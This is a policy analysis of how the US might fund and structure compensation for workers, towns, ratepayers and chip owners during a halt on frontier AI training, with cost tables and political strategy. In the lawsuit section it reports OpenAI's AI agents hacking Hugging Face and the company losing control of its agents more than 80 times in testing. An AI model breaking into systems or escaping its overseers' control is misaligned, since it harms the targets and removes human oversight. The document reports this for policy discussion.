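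Dependence on the levy could do more damage with AI than dependence on industry payments did with tobacco. If the government later had to restrict inference too, it would lose the levy just when more people needed compensation. The treasury would have to find the money elsewhere if it had guaranteed the payments, and if it hadn't, Loudoun County would have a reason to lobby against the restriction. Collecting the money early and forbidding the government to borrow against it would reduce this problem but not remove it.

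A levy also has to reach companies that would otherwise undercut those that pay it. Capable models are free to download, so a charge on the labs' sales would push some customers toward free models running on rented chips. A charge on computing in data centers would cover both the labs' models and the free ones. But it would miss data centers abroad, and a service delivered over the internet would be much harder to tax than a shipment of cigarettes.

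### Whether lawsuits could bring AI companies to the table

Congress can impose a levy on companies that oppose it, but a settlement needs their consent. Cigarette makers consented because they faced dozens of state lawsuits over enormous medical bills. AI companies do not yet face litigation on that scale.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. It adds that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California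 sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

The amount at stake is very hard to estimate. California's unfair-competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but $25 billion if it counted one for each of 10 million Californians (an invented number) who had relied on misleading assurances. Under the state's public-nuisance claim, a court could also order OpenAI to pay for removing the danger. In 2019, three former makers of lead paint settled a California public-nuisance case for $305 million. But such money goes toward repairing the harm, so an order against OpenAI might pay for better security and would not help an electrician who lost work in a halt.

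Most of the other state cases are about chatbots. Eight states sued OpenAI in October, mainly alleging that it claimed ChatGPT was safe when it gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged violence and suicide. Florida had brought a similar case in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Iowa included a separate claim about testing autonomous agents. A settlement of the chatbot claims would probably change how OpenAI serves teenagers but not how it trains its models.

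AI companies have fewer defenses than social media firms had. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have refused to apply to chatbots the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The labs have also talked openly about the risks, which makes it easier to prove that they knew of the danger but harder to prove that they hid it. Cigarette makers, by contrast, publicly denied what their own scientists told them. The larger weakness in the case against AI companies is that the worst harms people fear from AI haven't happened, whereas the states that sued tobacco companies could present bills for patients already treated.

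One lawsuit seeks something close to a halt. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that on 12 November four nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund, 2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

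The nonprofits will have trouble winning, partly because private plaintiffs under that law must show they have lost money or property. They ask only for an injunction, so if they won, the halt would begin with no money set aside for the people it hurt. A serious chance of victory might still persuade the companies to negotiate.

### What Meta's settlement adds

A large company can reverse its position quickly. In August 2026, less than ten days into a trial, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta guaranteed $12 billion. It will owe roughly $5 billion more, and tighten its limits on teenagers' use, if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable terms.

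That condition would be useful in an AI settlement. A lab could agree to a short pause in training immediately and a longer one once its rivals signed, which would ease its fear of falling behind. OpenAI already says it wants industry-wide rules (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). But a settlement among American companies would not bind Chinese labs.

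Meta also accepted an independent auditor with access to its staff and internal data. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) relays the complaint that the states won terms that would have been unconstitutional if imposed by law. This is an advantage of settling for a government planning a halt, because a lab that agreed to inspections would have little basis for later claiming that they were a taking.

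The states had more leverage over Meta than they have over OpenAI. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, compared with the 42 who sued Meta in 2023. Even a settlement as large as Meta's would be small beside the losses from a halt. The $12 billion guaranteed in that settlement would cover nearly all the lifetime losses of 100,000 technicians in good economic times, but hardly any of the losses to shareholders.

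### Tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes

Cigarette makers could afford their payments because they kept selling their main product to addicted smokers. They raised the price, and most smokers paid it. A frontier lab under a halt could sell only the models it already had, and its customers could switch to free models more easily than smokers can quit.

If the halt banned only training, the labs might still be able to pay. They would save much of what they spend on research, and the halt would protect them from new competitors with better models, so their remaining business could become more profitable for a few years. A levy could reasonably take part of that gain. If the halt also restricted existing models, the labs would have little left to sell, and the government would have to find most of the money for compensation elsewhere.

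## Designing a compensation package: a worked example

Suppose Congress bans large training runs in the United States for two years but lets companies keep selling access to their existing models. There is no treaty, so foreign labs can keep training. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an illustrative scenario in which a rival starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If Congress came to believe something similar, it might lift the ban after a year, so payments should be easy to stop early.

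### The cutoff date

A cutoff date keeps companies from investing in the hope of compensation. It could be the day the bill is published or 12 September 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown. The September date would save money and exclude investors who had been warned. The publication date is easier to defend, though, because Amodei's call was an essay by one chief executive, not a government proposal, and President Trump dismissed the idea two days later.

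OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025, doubling about every six months. At that rate, moving the cutoff back by six months would halve the number of a lab's chips that are eligible. Companies would be tempted to backdate their orders, so the government should rely on the chip makers' delivery records. If orders jumped in the weeks before publication, the news had probably leaked, and Congress should move the cutoff to before the jump.

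Workers need a different rule. Anyone who had held an affected job for at least three months when the ban began could qualify, since the payments would replace only part of their wages.

### Who may claim

Builders, technicians, dependent towns and electricity customers have stronger cases for compensation than companies, whose cases are weak. Some critics would pay companies nothing. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the US government is already bailing out the industry through direct investments, tax credits and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will supply Microsoft. If a government does pay a company, it should at least subtract such support from the company's claim.

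The one practical reason to still pay chip owners is to get control of their chips, so the budget lists a chip purchase as a separate option.

Deciding whom to pay for a chip is complicated. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power, but outside investors own part of some data centers and lenders hold some of the chips as collateral. Epoch AI notes that its estimates don't follow strict legal definitions of ownership, so a government would need its own register of chip owners.

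The register should allow one claim per chip serial number, paid to the legal owner. Paying the tenant would sometimes be fairer, because a lab may owe rent on chips it can no longer use for training. But that would require officials to read thousands of private leases. The owner, tenant and lender can divide a single payment among themselves. If two claims arrive for the same chip, officials should pay neither until the parties agree.

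### The no-halt baseline

For chips, rents in contracts signed before the cutoff are harder to manipulate than a forecast, but they leave out growth that might have happened without the halt.

If only one country halts development, rents abroad can serve as a check on the estimated loss. Suppose rents fall from $3 to $2 an hour in the United States, where the halt applies, and from $3 to $2.70 abroad. The difference suggests that the halt caused about 70 cents of the American fall. This comparison would overstate the loss if American labs had moved their training abroad and pushed up rents there, so it works better as a check than as the main rule.

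The baseline for workers is last year's pay, and for towns and counties it should be last year's actual revenue, even though this shortchanges a county that was still growing. Loudoun County has overestimated its data-center revenue before, and a county that expected compensation would have more reason to forecast optimistically. Officials should also be suspicious if a company's claim assumes faster growth than it had forecast to investors.

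### Choosing the instruments

| Instrument | Best suited to | Main advantage | Main danger | Use in this package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse auction | Many small chip owners | Competition lowers the price | Too few bidders, as in some German coal auctions | Only if the government buys chips |
| Purchase at depreciated cost | Large owners with clear accounts | Needs no forecast | Pays more to companies that assumed a longer life for their chips | No; a rent formula is fairer |
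| Standby payments | Chips with no permitted use | End when the halt ends | Owners leave usable chips idle | Rarely |
| Loan guarantees | Sound companies short of cash | Need little money at first | Taxpayers take on risks that lenders charged for | Rarely, and in return for shares |
| Public purchase of idle data centers | Bankrupt owners | The public gets computing power cheaply | Governments bid up the price | Only at court auctions |
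| Payments that begin if the halt is extended | Chip owners | Cost nothing if the halt ends on time | May deter a justified extension | Yes |
| Wage insurance | Workers who take lower-paid jobs | Covers a loss that unemployment benefits miss | No help to people who can't find work | Yes, with higher unemployment benefits |
| Grants to towns | Counties that depend on data centers | Protect schools and services | Towns save less if they expect help | Yes, for part of the loss |
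| Relief for electricity customers | Households and small businesses | Helps people who had no choice of utility | Data-center owners escape their contracts | Yes, after the owners have paid |

**Standby payments** make sense for a power plant that has to stay ready, but most training chips could serve customers instead. Anthropic describes its computing power in its listing documents as "a single, fungible pool", as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes, but also warns that it could be left with leased infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs. The government should pay for an idle chip only after the owner has offered it at the market rent and found no customer. If the number of idle chips rises while customers elsewhere are waiting for capacity, the payments are too generous.

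**The public cloud** comes from Ramzanali, who wrote about an AI crash, not a halt. In a crash, neoclouds and the special-purpose companies that own data centers might go bankrupt, and courts might auction their sites at very low prices. Ramzanali suggests that federal and state governments buy some of these sites and offer cloud computing as a public service. The national laboratories could run them and give researchers access through the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation is piloting. Ramzanali warns public bidders not to drive prices up.

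The idea fits a long or strict halt better than this one, because few data centers would fail while inference continued. It would also be expensive. By Huang's figures, a 100-megawatt site costs $5 billion to $6 billion to build, so even at 30 cents on the dollar the government would pay $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion, before electricity and staff. For a two-year halt, renting is probably better, since the government wouldn't be left with aging chips. Ramzanali mentions a proposal for companies to lease spare capacity to public computing systems.

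**Loan guarantees** cost the government little unless borrowers default. If it guaranteed $10 billion of loans, a fifth of them defaulted and lenders recovered half of what they were owed, the cost would be $1 billion. If half of the loans defaulted, roughly the risk investors saw in CoreWeave in October, the cost would be $2.5 billion.

**Shares or a claim on later profits** are a reasonable condition for helping a company that might recover. Ramzanali also wants the public to get equity stakes in return for any relief to firms. Suppose a neocloud is worth $20 billion during the halt, and the government guarantees $2 billion of its debt in return for an option to buy 5% of the company at that valuation. If the company recovers to $50 billion, the option is worth $1.5 billion.

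The government shouldn't demand shares when it buys chips at their market price, because it already gets the chips. It should also avoid owning shares in frontier labs, because their value would probably rise when the halt ended, which would give the treasury a reason to lift the halt too soon. A fixed fee or a claim on a data center's rent would create a weaker incentive.

**Payments that begin if the halt is extended** address the risk that a temporary halt becomes permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives the example of Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium, which was supposed to last three months but shut down plants that never reopened.

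Epoch AI estimates that the five largest developers were using AI chips equivalent to 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. If half of that capacity went to research and training, the ban would affect about 3.1 million H100 equivalents. At 70% use, paying half of a $1-an-hour fall in rent would then cost about $9.5 billion for each extra year.

Owners would still lose money, so they wouldn't want the halt extended just to collect the payment. The cost would make Congress think carefully before each extension, but it might also deter a badly needed one. Congress could reduce that danger by setting the money aside in advance.

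### Pricing three versions

The first version covers only what the law is likely to require, plus inspections. The second adds compensation for workers, towns and electricity customers. The third adds chip purchases as well. Many of the inputs are guesses, and the low and high totals assume that every guess is wrong in the same direction.

| Item | Main estimate | Cost over the program | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
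| Inspectors and auditors | 2,000 people at $250,000 a year for two years | $1.0 billion | $0.5–2.0 billion |
| Awards for leaked secrets and broken federal contracts | A few successful claims | $0.5 billion | $0–3.0 billion |
| **Version 1: legal minimum** | | **$1.5 billion** | **$0.5–5.0 billion** |
| Builders | 100,000 people at $13,800 each | $1.4 billion | $0.4–5.7 billion |
| Permanent staff | 20,000 people at $65,000 each | $1.3 billion | $0.3–7.8 billion |
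| Towns | Half of $4 billion in lost revenue | $2.0 billion | $0.5–5.0 billion |
| Electricity customers | Half the two-year cost of unused lines for 10,000 megawatts | $1.0 billion | $0.1–6.2 billion |
| **Version 2: version 1 plus workers, towns and customers** | | **$7.2 billion** | **$1.8–30 billion** |
| Chip purchase | 1 million H100 equivalents at $20,000 | $20 billion | $3–102 billion |
| **Version 3: version 2 plus chips** | | **$27 billion** | **$5–132 billion** |

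The payment to builders follows the electrician in the earlier example. The government would add $900 a week to her unemployment benefits for eight weeks, then make up half of her $300 weekly pay cut for the other 44:

8 × $900 + 44 × $150 = $13,800.

The low estimate assumes 30,000 such workers. The high one assumes 250,000 and a recession in which each spends 20 weeks looking for work.

Wage insurance would pay permanent staff half of the $130,000 lifetime loss estimated for technicians, spread over several years. The number of people ranges from 5,000 in the low case to 60,000 in the high case, where the loss is doubled to allow for a deep recession. The government would insure pay only up to about $100,000 a year, so that most of the money wouldn't go to researchers.

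Loudoun County would lose about $500 million over two years if companies halved their equipment purchases. The estimate for towns assumes that national losses are eight times Loudoun's, or about $4 billion, but that multiple is little more than a guess. The range allows for national losses of $1 billion to $10 billion.

The electricity estimate scales up the example of a $200 million line, which cost customers about $42 million in its first two years. Fifty such lines would cost $2.1 billion over the same period, and data-center owners would cover half of that through their contracts. The low case assumes unused lines built to serve 3,000 megawatts, with owners covering 85% of the cost, and the high case assumes 30,000 megawatts, with owners covering none.

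The chip price comes from the valuation rule used earlier. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour under the halt and rents fall 23% a year, it would earn about $18,500 over four years after running costs, discounted at 10%, so its owner should be willing to sell for $20,000. The low estimate is 300,000 chips at $10,000 each. The high estimate is 3.1 million chips at $33,000 each, which is about what a chip would have earned without a halt.

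Changing one input at a time shows which matters most in the third version:

| Input | Range tried | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips bought | 300,000 to 3.1 million | $13–69 billion |
| Price per chip | $10,000 to $33,000 | $17–40 billion |
| Number of job losses and their severity | As above | $25–38 billion |
| Cost of unused power lines | As above | $26–32 billion |
| Inspections and legal awards | As above | $26–31 billion |
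| Towns' lost revenue | As above | $26–30 billion |

The total depends most on the number of chips, which the government chooses. In the second version, job losses matter most and could put the total anywhere from $5 billion to $18 billion. Better payroll records would therefore improve the estimate more than a better forecast of chip rents.

### Capping the total

Without a cap, contract claims could far exceed the budget. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Covering a tenth of that would cost $52 billion, seven times the cost of the whole second version.

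A fixed cap limits government spending but could leave workers short in a recession, when they would need the money most. An open-ended promise would avoid that shortfall but give every claimant a reason to ask for more. A reasonable compromise is to cap the second version at $12 billion, pay workers first, and have Congress add money for them from general taxes if national unemployment passes 8%. The extra money might be needed because, in the worst case, workers alone would need $13.5 billion, which is more than the cap.

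Congress should also decide in advance whose payments would shrink if the money ran short. Otherwise the best-organized claimants would probably be paid first. If company claims used up much of the fund before most laid-off workers applied, the order of payment would need correcting.

### Finding the money

A levy on the use of AI chips could pay for the second version. If 10 million chips run 70% of the time,

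10 million × 8,760 hours × 0.7 = about 61 billion hours a year.

A charge of 10 cents an hour would raise about $6.1 billion a year, or $12.3 billion over two years. If the chips ran only half the time, it would raise $4.4 billion a year.

Ten million H100 equivalents is a plausible number. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total at more than 15 million in January. If two-thirds were in the United States, the levy would have covered 10 million then, and the total has grown since.

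| Budget | Levy needed over two years |
|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1.2 cents an hour |
| Version 2 | 6 cents |
| Version 2, highest estimate | 24 cents |
| Version 3 | 22 cents |
| Version 3, highest estimate | $1.07 |

The last figure is more than half of a $2 rent, so a levy could not realistically pay for a very large chip purchase.

A flat charge per chip would favor the newest hardware. Ten cents is 3.6% of the October rent on an H100 but only about 1% of the November rent on a B200. Charging per H100 equivalent would be fairer, because the charge would be twice as high for a chip with twice the computing power.

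Chip owners would probably bear most of the levy at first. They can't quickly reduce the number of chips they own, and customers won't pay more just because the owner's costs have risen. The government must therefore leave the levy out of any calculation of lost rent, or it will refund the levy as compensation. Over time, owners would buy fewer chips, and customers would pay more.

General taxation would be steadier than the levy and harder to avoid by moving work abroad, but it would make people who had no part in AI pay for the consequences of stopping it. The levy seems better for the expected costs, with general taxes kept in reserve for a recession. However, others may want the levy's revenue for different purposes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

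Congress would have to pass the levy as a tax. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. Fortune (2025) reported that legal experts questioned whether this was an export tax, which the Constitution forbids. A charge on computing inside US data centers would be easier to defend in court if it didn't single out foreign customers.

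Officials should compare the chip-hours that companies report with their sales of AI services. If taxed chip-hours fell while American customers used as much AI as before, companies would probably be moving the work to untaxed data centers abroad.

### Checking that training has stopped

The simplest rule comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. During a pause, a lab could use its computing power only to serve outside customers and would have to leave the rest idle. Auditors would then only need to check whether each chip was doing paid work for someone else.

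That rule would also stop most safety research, which is often the reason for a pause. The AI Futures Project would like to allow such research but thinks regulators would struggle to distinguish it from capabilities research. For a slowdown short of a full pause, it suggests reserving some computing power for safety research and making labs publish the results. It would start with about 5%, a level at which misuse would do limited harm. A lab that used this allowance to improve its models would pay for the work and share the benefit with its competitors. The same allowance seems worth including here.

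Labs could still prepare for the end of the halt by producing training data in advance. They could also train on their customers' data or buy material another company generated with AI. The AI Futures Project would ban both of these practices and give auditors the same access as employees. It also suggests interviewing and protecting whistleblowers.

Compensation adds another way to cheat, because an owner could collect standby payments for chips that are secretly training a model. Idle chips use little electricity, so a supposedly idle cluster that draws close to full power should prompt an immediate inspection.

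Small owners are harder to inspect because there are so many of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and start-ups that move their chips into large data centers. At $1,000 per chip, moving 50,000 chips would cost $50 million, a small addition to the budget.

Inspection would become more valuable if China joined the halt. In Gan's model, a country stays in an agreement only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than the country gains from cooperation. Computing power keeps growing during the halt, so a cheater could advance faster each month, and deterring it takes more monitoring. In the main example, cooperation lasts 18.9 months, less than the planned two years. It would last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, and there would be no agreement if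 monitoring cost twice as much. Money spent on making inspections cheaper might therefore do more to preserve a joint halt than money paid to chip owners.

### What happens to the chips when the halt ends

If chip makers keep selling new chips during the halt, labs will have far more computing power at the end than at the start, and could then make up for much of the lost time. Researchers call this an overhang.

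In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan models development from the point where AI automates coding to the point where it outperforms top experts at almost everything. Without a halt, this takes 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. By the same formula, a two-year halt at the start would let computing power grow sixteenfold, and development afterwards would take only about six and a half months. AI would therefore reach the second point about 12 and a half months later than without the halt. If computing power didn't grow during the halt, the delay would be the full 24 months.

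Gan finds that faster development after a pause can reduce the danger, although it sounds like an argument against pausing. In the scenario, a full-speed race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, a figure from the AI Futures Project's worked example. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance by 4.72 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety during the pause.

Gan reaches this result by adding up the monthly risk over the whole period. Waiting with a relatively weak model adds 0.028 to the total, but the lab then spends less time with each of the more dangerous models, which removes 0.201, so the total falls by 0.173. A later pause leaves a more dangerous model running during the pause, so one that begins after month 12.8 raises the total risk.

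The result depends on Gan's assumption, which some researchers question, that each step in capability is equally dangerous however fast a lab takes it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose work Gan cites, point out that if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, catching up quickly could add risk. The AI Futures Project worries that computing power left unused during an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff once the agreement ended. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also lists such an overhang among the ways a pause could backfire.

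*Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* concludes that there are none, which is some reason to doubt that AI progress would jump straight back to its old trend after a halt. But few other technologies have had a main input that doubled every six months, so the historical record is only weak evidence about AI.

This disagreement affects what a government should do with any chips it buys. Suppose it buys a million H100 equivalents for $20,000 each and the halt lasts two years. The table shows present values at a 10% discount rate, assuming storage costs $500 per chip a year. The ranges depend on whether rents recover after the halt.

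| Treatment | Money recovered per chip | Net cost of a million chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rent out for inference, then sell | $18,500 to $23,200 | From a $1.5 billion loss to a $3.2 billion gain |
| Mothball, then sell | $4,900 to $9,500, before storage costs | $11 billion to $16 billion |
| Destroy | Nothing | $20 billion |

Renting the chips out is much cheaper and might even make money, although the cost of data center space could turn that gain into a loss. It also keeps computing power available to customers. But someone could switch the chips back to training within hours, so they would need constant inspection.

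Mothballed chips are easier to guard, but they would keep losing value and be ready for training as soon as the halt ended. Destruction is the only choice a later government can't reverse, which might reassure a rival country. Scher and colleagues would count retired chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction.

However, destroying a million chips would remove only about 16% of the computing power that the five largest developers had at the end of 2025. If computing power kept doubling every six months, they would replace the loss in about six weeks. Paying $20 billion for so short a delay is hard to justify unless the government also limits new training clusters. With such a limit, developers could keep using most of their old chips to serve customers.

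*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a middle course called a compute reserve. A government would buy most or all of the newest chips at fair market value, rent them out for less risky work, and release them for frontier development in stages. It might review the evidence every six months and fill only half of the outstanding orders if progress seemed too fast. The paper acknowledges that this would need a lot of money upfront, could raise chip prices, and would give officials unusual power over an entire technology.

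A reserve on that scale would cost far more than this package. The government could achieve something similar by raising the training limit gradually. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* recommends planning what will follow a ceiling before imposing one, because the law might expire, the government might change its mind after a rival's breakthrough, or a court might strike the law down. When Congress passes the halt, it could also schedule the permitted size of a training run to double every six months afterward, provided that new models pass safety tests. It should put this schedule in a separate act, so that a court striking down the whole halt law would not remove the schedule too.

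Unlike standby payments, wage insurance should continue after the halt until the promised period ends, because a technician who has taken a lower-paid job won't automatically get the old one back. Grants to towns could shrink as companies resumed buying equipment. If the halt ended early, the levy would have to continue until it had covered the wage insurance already promised.

Labs will prepare for the end date whatever the schedule. If they sign leases for huge training clusters that start the day after the halt, they either expect the limit to disappear at once or don't believe the government will enforce it. Inspectors should ask to see those leases at least six months before the halt ends, while Congress still has time to act.

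## Getting a package passed

President Trump opposes slowing AI development. Unless he changed his mind, a bill like the one in the worked example would need a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress to override his veto. Compensation could win some of those votes, but compensating the wrong people could lose more votes than it gained.

### Why a worthwhile policy can fail

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a few organized losers can defeat a much larger group of winners. Suppose a halt would cost five cloud companies $10 billion each and be worth $1,000 to each of 130 million households (the figures are invented). The households would gain $130 billion, more than twice what the companies would lose. But a household that gives $50 to a campaign for the halt hardly changes the outcome, and it gets the same benefit if it gives nothing. A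 company that spends $100 million on lobbying might lower the chance of a halt by five percentage points, which would save it

$10 billion × 5% = $500 million on average.

Paying the company half its loss would reduce that saving to $250 million, so lobbying would still be worthwhile. The government would have to cover more than 80% of the loss to remove the company's financial reason to fight. A promise that large would also encourage bad investments unless the cutoff date had already passed.

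Investors can afford to spend far more than they have so far. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The $100 million is one dollar for every $200,000 that McCluskey expects shareholders to lose in a pause.

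A cheaper answer to Olson's problem is to pay groups that are already organized and have modest losses. Construction unions and county governments have staff, members and contacts in many congressional districts. If a bill would replace part of their lost income, they have a reason to support it or at least stay neutral.

Voters may also reject a policy that would help most of them because they can't tell in advance who will gain. Fernandez and Rodrik showed this in *Resistance to Reform* (1991). Take 100 voters and a reform that gives 51 of them $5 each and costs the other 49 $1 each. Suppose 49 of the winners know they will win. The other 51 voters know only that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, so each expects

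(2 × $5 − 49 × $1) / 51 = −$0.76.

All 51 vote no, and the reform fails even though it would leave a majority better off. If the bill also taxed each winner $1 and paid each loser $1, nobody could end up worse off. Each undecided voter would then expect to gain about 16 cents, and the reform would pass.

Many workers would be equally unsure how an AI halt would affect them. An office worker doesn't know whether the next model would have replaced him, and an electrician doesn't know whether the owner of her site would finish the building. Congress could reduce that uncertainty by publishing exact eligibility rules before the vote. Payments should start automatically when someone loses an affected job, unlike under Trade Adjustment Assistance, where workers first had to petition the Labor Department and show that trade had contributed to their layoffs.

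That program also shows the risk that a later government will break the promise. Congress let the program's authority to admit new workers lapse in July 2022, although people were still losing jobs to imports. Once a reform is in place, the winners have little reason to keep paying the losers, who can't take back the support they gave earlier.

Money already in a trust fund is harder to take back than money that needs a vote every year. Congress could also make wage insurance a legal entitlement and sign contracts with the counties, since *Winstar* suggests courts would hold the government to them. Money from the chip levy would come in over two years, but many builders would lose work within weeks, so the Treasury would have to advance the first payments.

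### Spain's coal agreement

In October 2018, after six weeks of talks with unions, mining companies and regional governments, Spain's Socialist government agreed to close 28 coal mines by the end of 2019. About 1,700 miners and subcontractors would lose their jobs. Miners over 48, or with 25 years of service, could retire early. Younger miners would get €10,000 plus 35 days' pay for every year they had worked, and retraining. The government also promised €250 million of support and investment for the mining areas through 2027.

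Political scientists compared the Socialists' results in coal-mining municipalities with those in similar places without mines, before and after the agreement. This method excludes changes that happened everywhere, such as a national swing to the party. In the 2019 election, the Socialist vote share grew by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities than in the others. Even a small gain is surprising for a party that had just closed the main local industry, because governments usually lose votes where trade destroys jobs.

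Interviews with people who negotiated or observed the deal suggested that the unions did much to win support for it, because their members and neighbors trusted them to judge whether the terms were fair. A government that designed a similar package alone might not get the same support.

Conditions in Spain were unusually favorable for such a deal. The mines depended on subsidies, and EU rules required uncompetitive mines that took state aid to close by the end of 2018. Voters were therefore comparing closure with help to closure that might have come without it. The same researchers point out that such deals are harder to negotiate where the industry is profitable. AI companies are still expanding, so their workers have more to lose and their owners have less reason to negotiate.

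Data-center builders also differ from miners, who often live near one another in towns that have depended on coal for generations. Many electricians travel from project to project and vote elsewhere. The electoral benefit of paying them would be spread across many districts, while voters in a county such as Loudoun might reward or punish their representative for what happened to the county's budget.

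### How voters would spend the money

The Spanish agreement paid workers and regions together, so the election result can't show which payment mattered more. *Creating Climate Coalitions* (Gaikwad, Genovese and Tingley, 2022) surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States and India, along with separate samples from fossil fuel regions. It asked people to divide the money raised by making dirty energy more expensive among options that included payments to workers who lost their jobs, protection against floods and other climate damage, investment in green technology, and equal rebates for everyone.

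People in coal regions gave more to displaced workers than the general public did. They were also more likely to want help for the whole community instead of individual payments, which Gaikwad and colleagues attribute to a strong shared identity in places where families have worked in the same industry for generations. The general public preferred green investment and rebates, but the average respondent in both countries was willing to spend a meaningful amount on fossil fuel workers.

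Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) found something similar with a different method. In a representative US sample, climate packages that included retraining for fossil fuel workers had more support than packages without it.

Surveys about hypothetical policies probably overstate support, because respondents haven't yet seen advertisements against the plan. The Spanish result is stronger in that respect, since people cast real votes. Together, the surveys and the Spanish result are fairly good evidence that paying workers and regions can win support, and that a package should include something for the wider public. In the worked example, that would be relief on electricity bills.

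None of this research tested whether voters would accept payments to companies. Spanish mining firms took part in the talks, but the election study did not measure the effect of anything they received, and the survey offered no option to pay owners.

### Who backs a slowdown and who opposes one

The heads of several leading labs support slowing down if their competitors do too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk endorsed this in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned of the danger to humanity. Altman welcomed federal safety standards but said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a new law. None of the three asked for a binding halt. Money would do little to change the labs' position, because they mainly want assurance that their rivals will stop as well.

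Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the opposite side. In August he said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but by mid-September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He wanted the country to move as fast as it could, although Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* adds that he didn't think this should mean releasing unsafe products. Days later he called fears about AI's existential threat a "distraction" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

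Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, stepped in while the board looked for a successor (Stanciuc, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*, 2026). A new chief executive may speak more cautiously, but Nvidia will still make its money from selling new chips. Guaranteed orders for permitted uses might soften its opposition, while a government purchase of old chips would pay Nvidia's customers rather than Nvidia.

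The administration rejected the September appeal within two days. Saunders says that Trump attributed the warnings to "negative forces" and that David Sacks, who shaped the administration's hands-off policy, told the labs they didn't need anyone's permission to slow down. Kevin Hassett, speaking for the administration, said it was studying a kill switch but would like the private sector to run any slowdown.

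House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said companies were responsible for making their products safe. Some Republicans want the federal government to do more. Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said so on the same Sunday, though he too ruled out a moratorium. Johnson will lose control of the House's agenda when Democrats take the majority in January.

Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further than most Democrats, calling in December 2025 for a national moratorium on building data centers. That would hurt different people than a training ban would. Labs could keep training in existing data centers, while builders would lose work. Building trades unions have generally welcomed data centers because their members build them, so a construction moratorium would divide Sanders from unions that might accept a training ban with wage insurance.

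Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, had called for a moratorium on data centers until the state legislature could meet. Senator-elect James Talarico, also a Democrat, campaigned on ending a sales-tax exemption for data centers that could cost the state $3.3 billion. An organizer in El Paso said rural voters resented hearing there was no money for schools while data centers received billions. Candidates who won with that message would find it awkward to support payments to data-center owners.

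Congress has been more willing to protect electricity customers. The Ratepayer Protection Act, the bill on stranded grid costs, had a Republican and a Democratic sponsor and passed its House committee unanimously. But the vote was easy partly because the bill requires so little. Saunders points out that it doesn't apply where a state has already held a proceeding on the question, which may exempt many of the utilities with the most data centers. The vote is therefore weak evidence that both parties would pay for stranded power lines after a halt.

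American politicians who refuse to slow down AI development most often cite China as the reason. The Chinese government proposed a world organization for AI cooperation in July 2025, but it did not propose a limit on training. Payments to American workers would not reassure members of Congress who fear that China would keep training, so they would first need an agreement that inspectors could verify.

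### What voters have said so far

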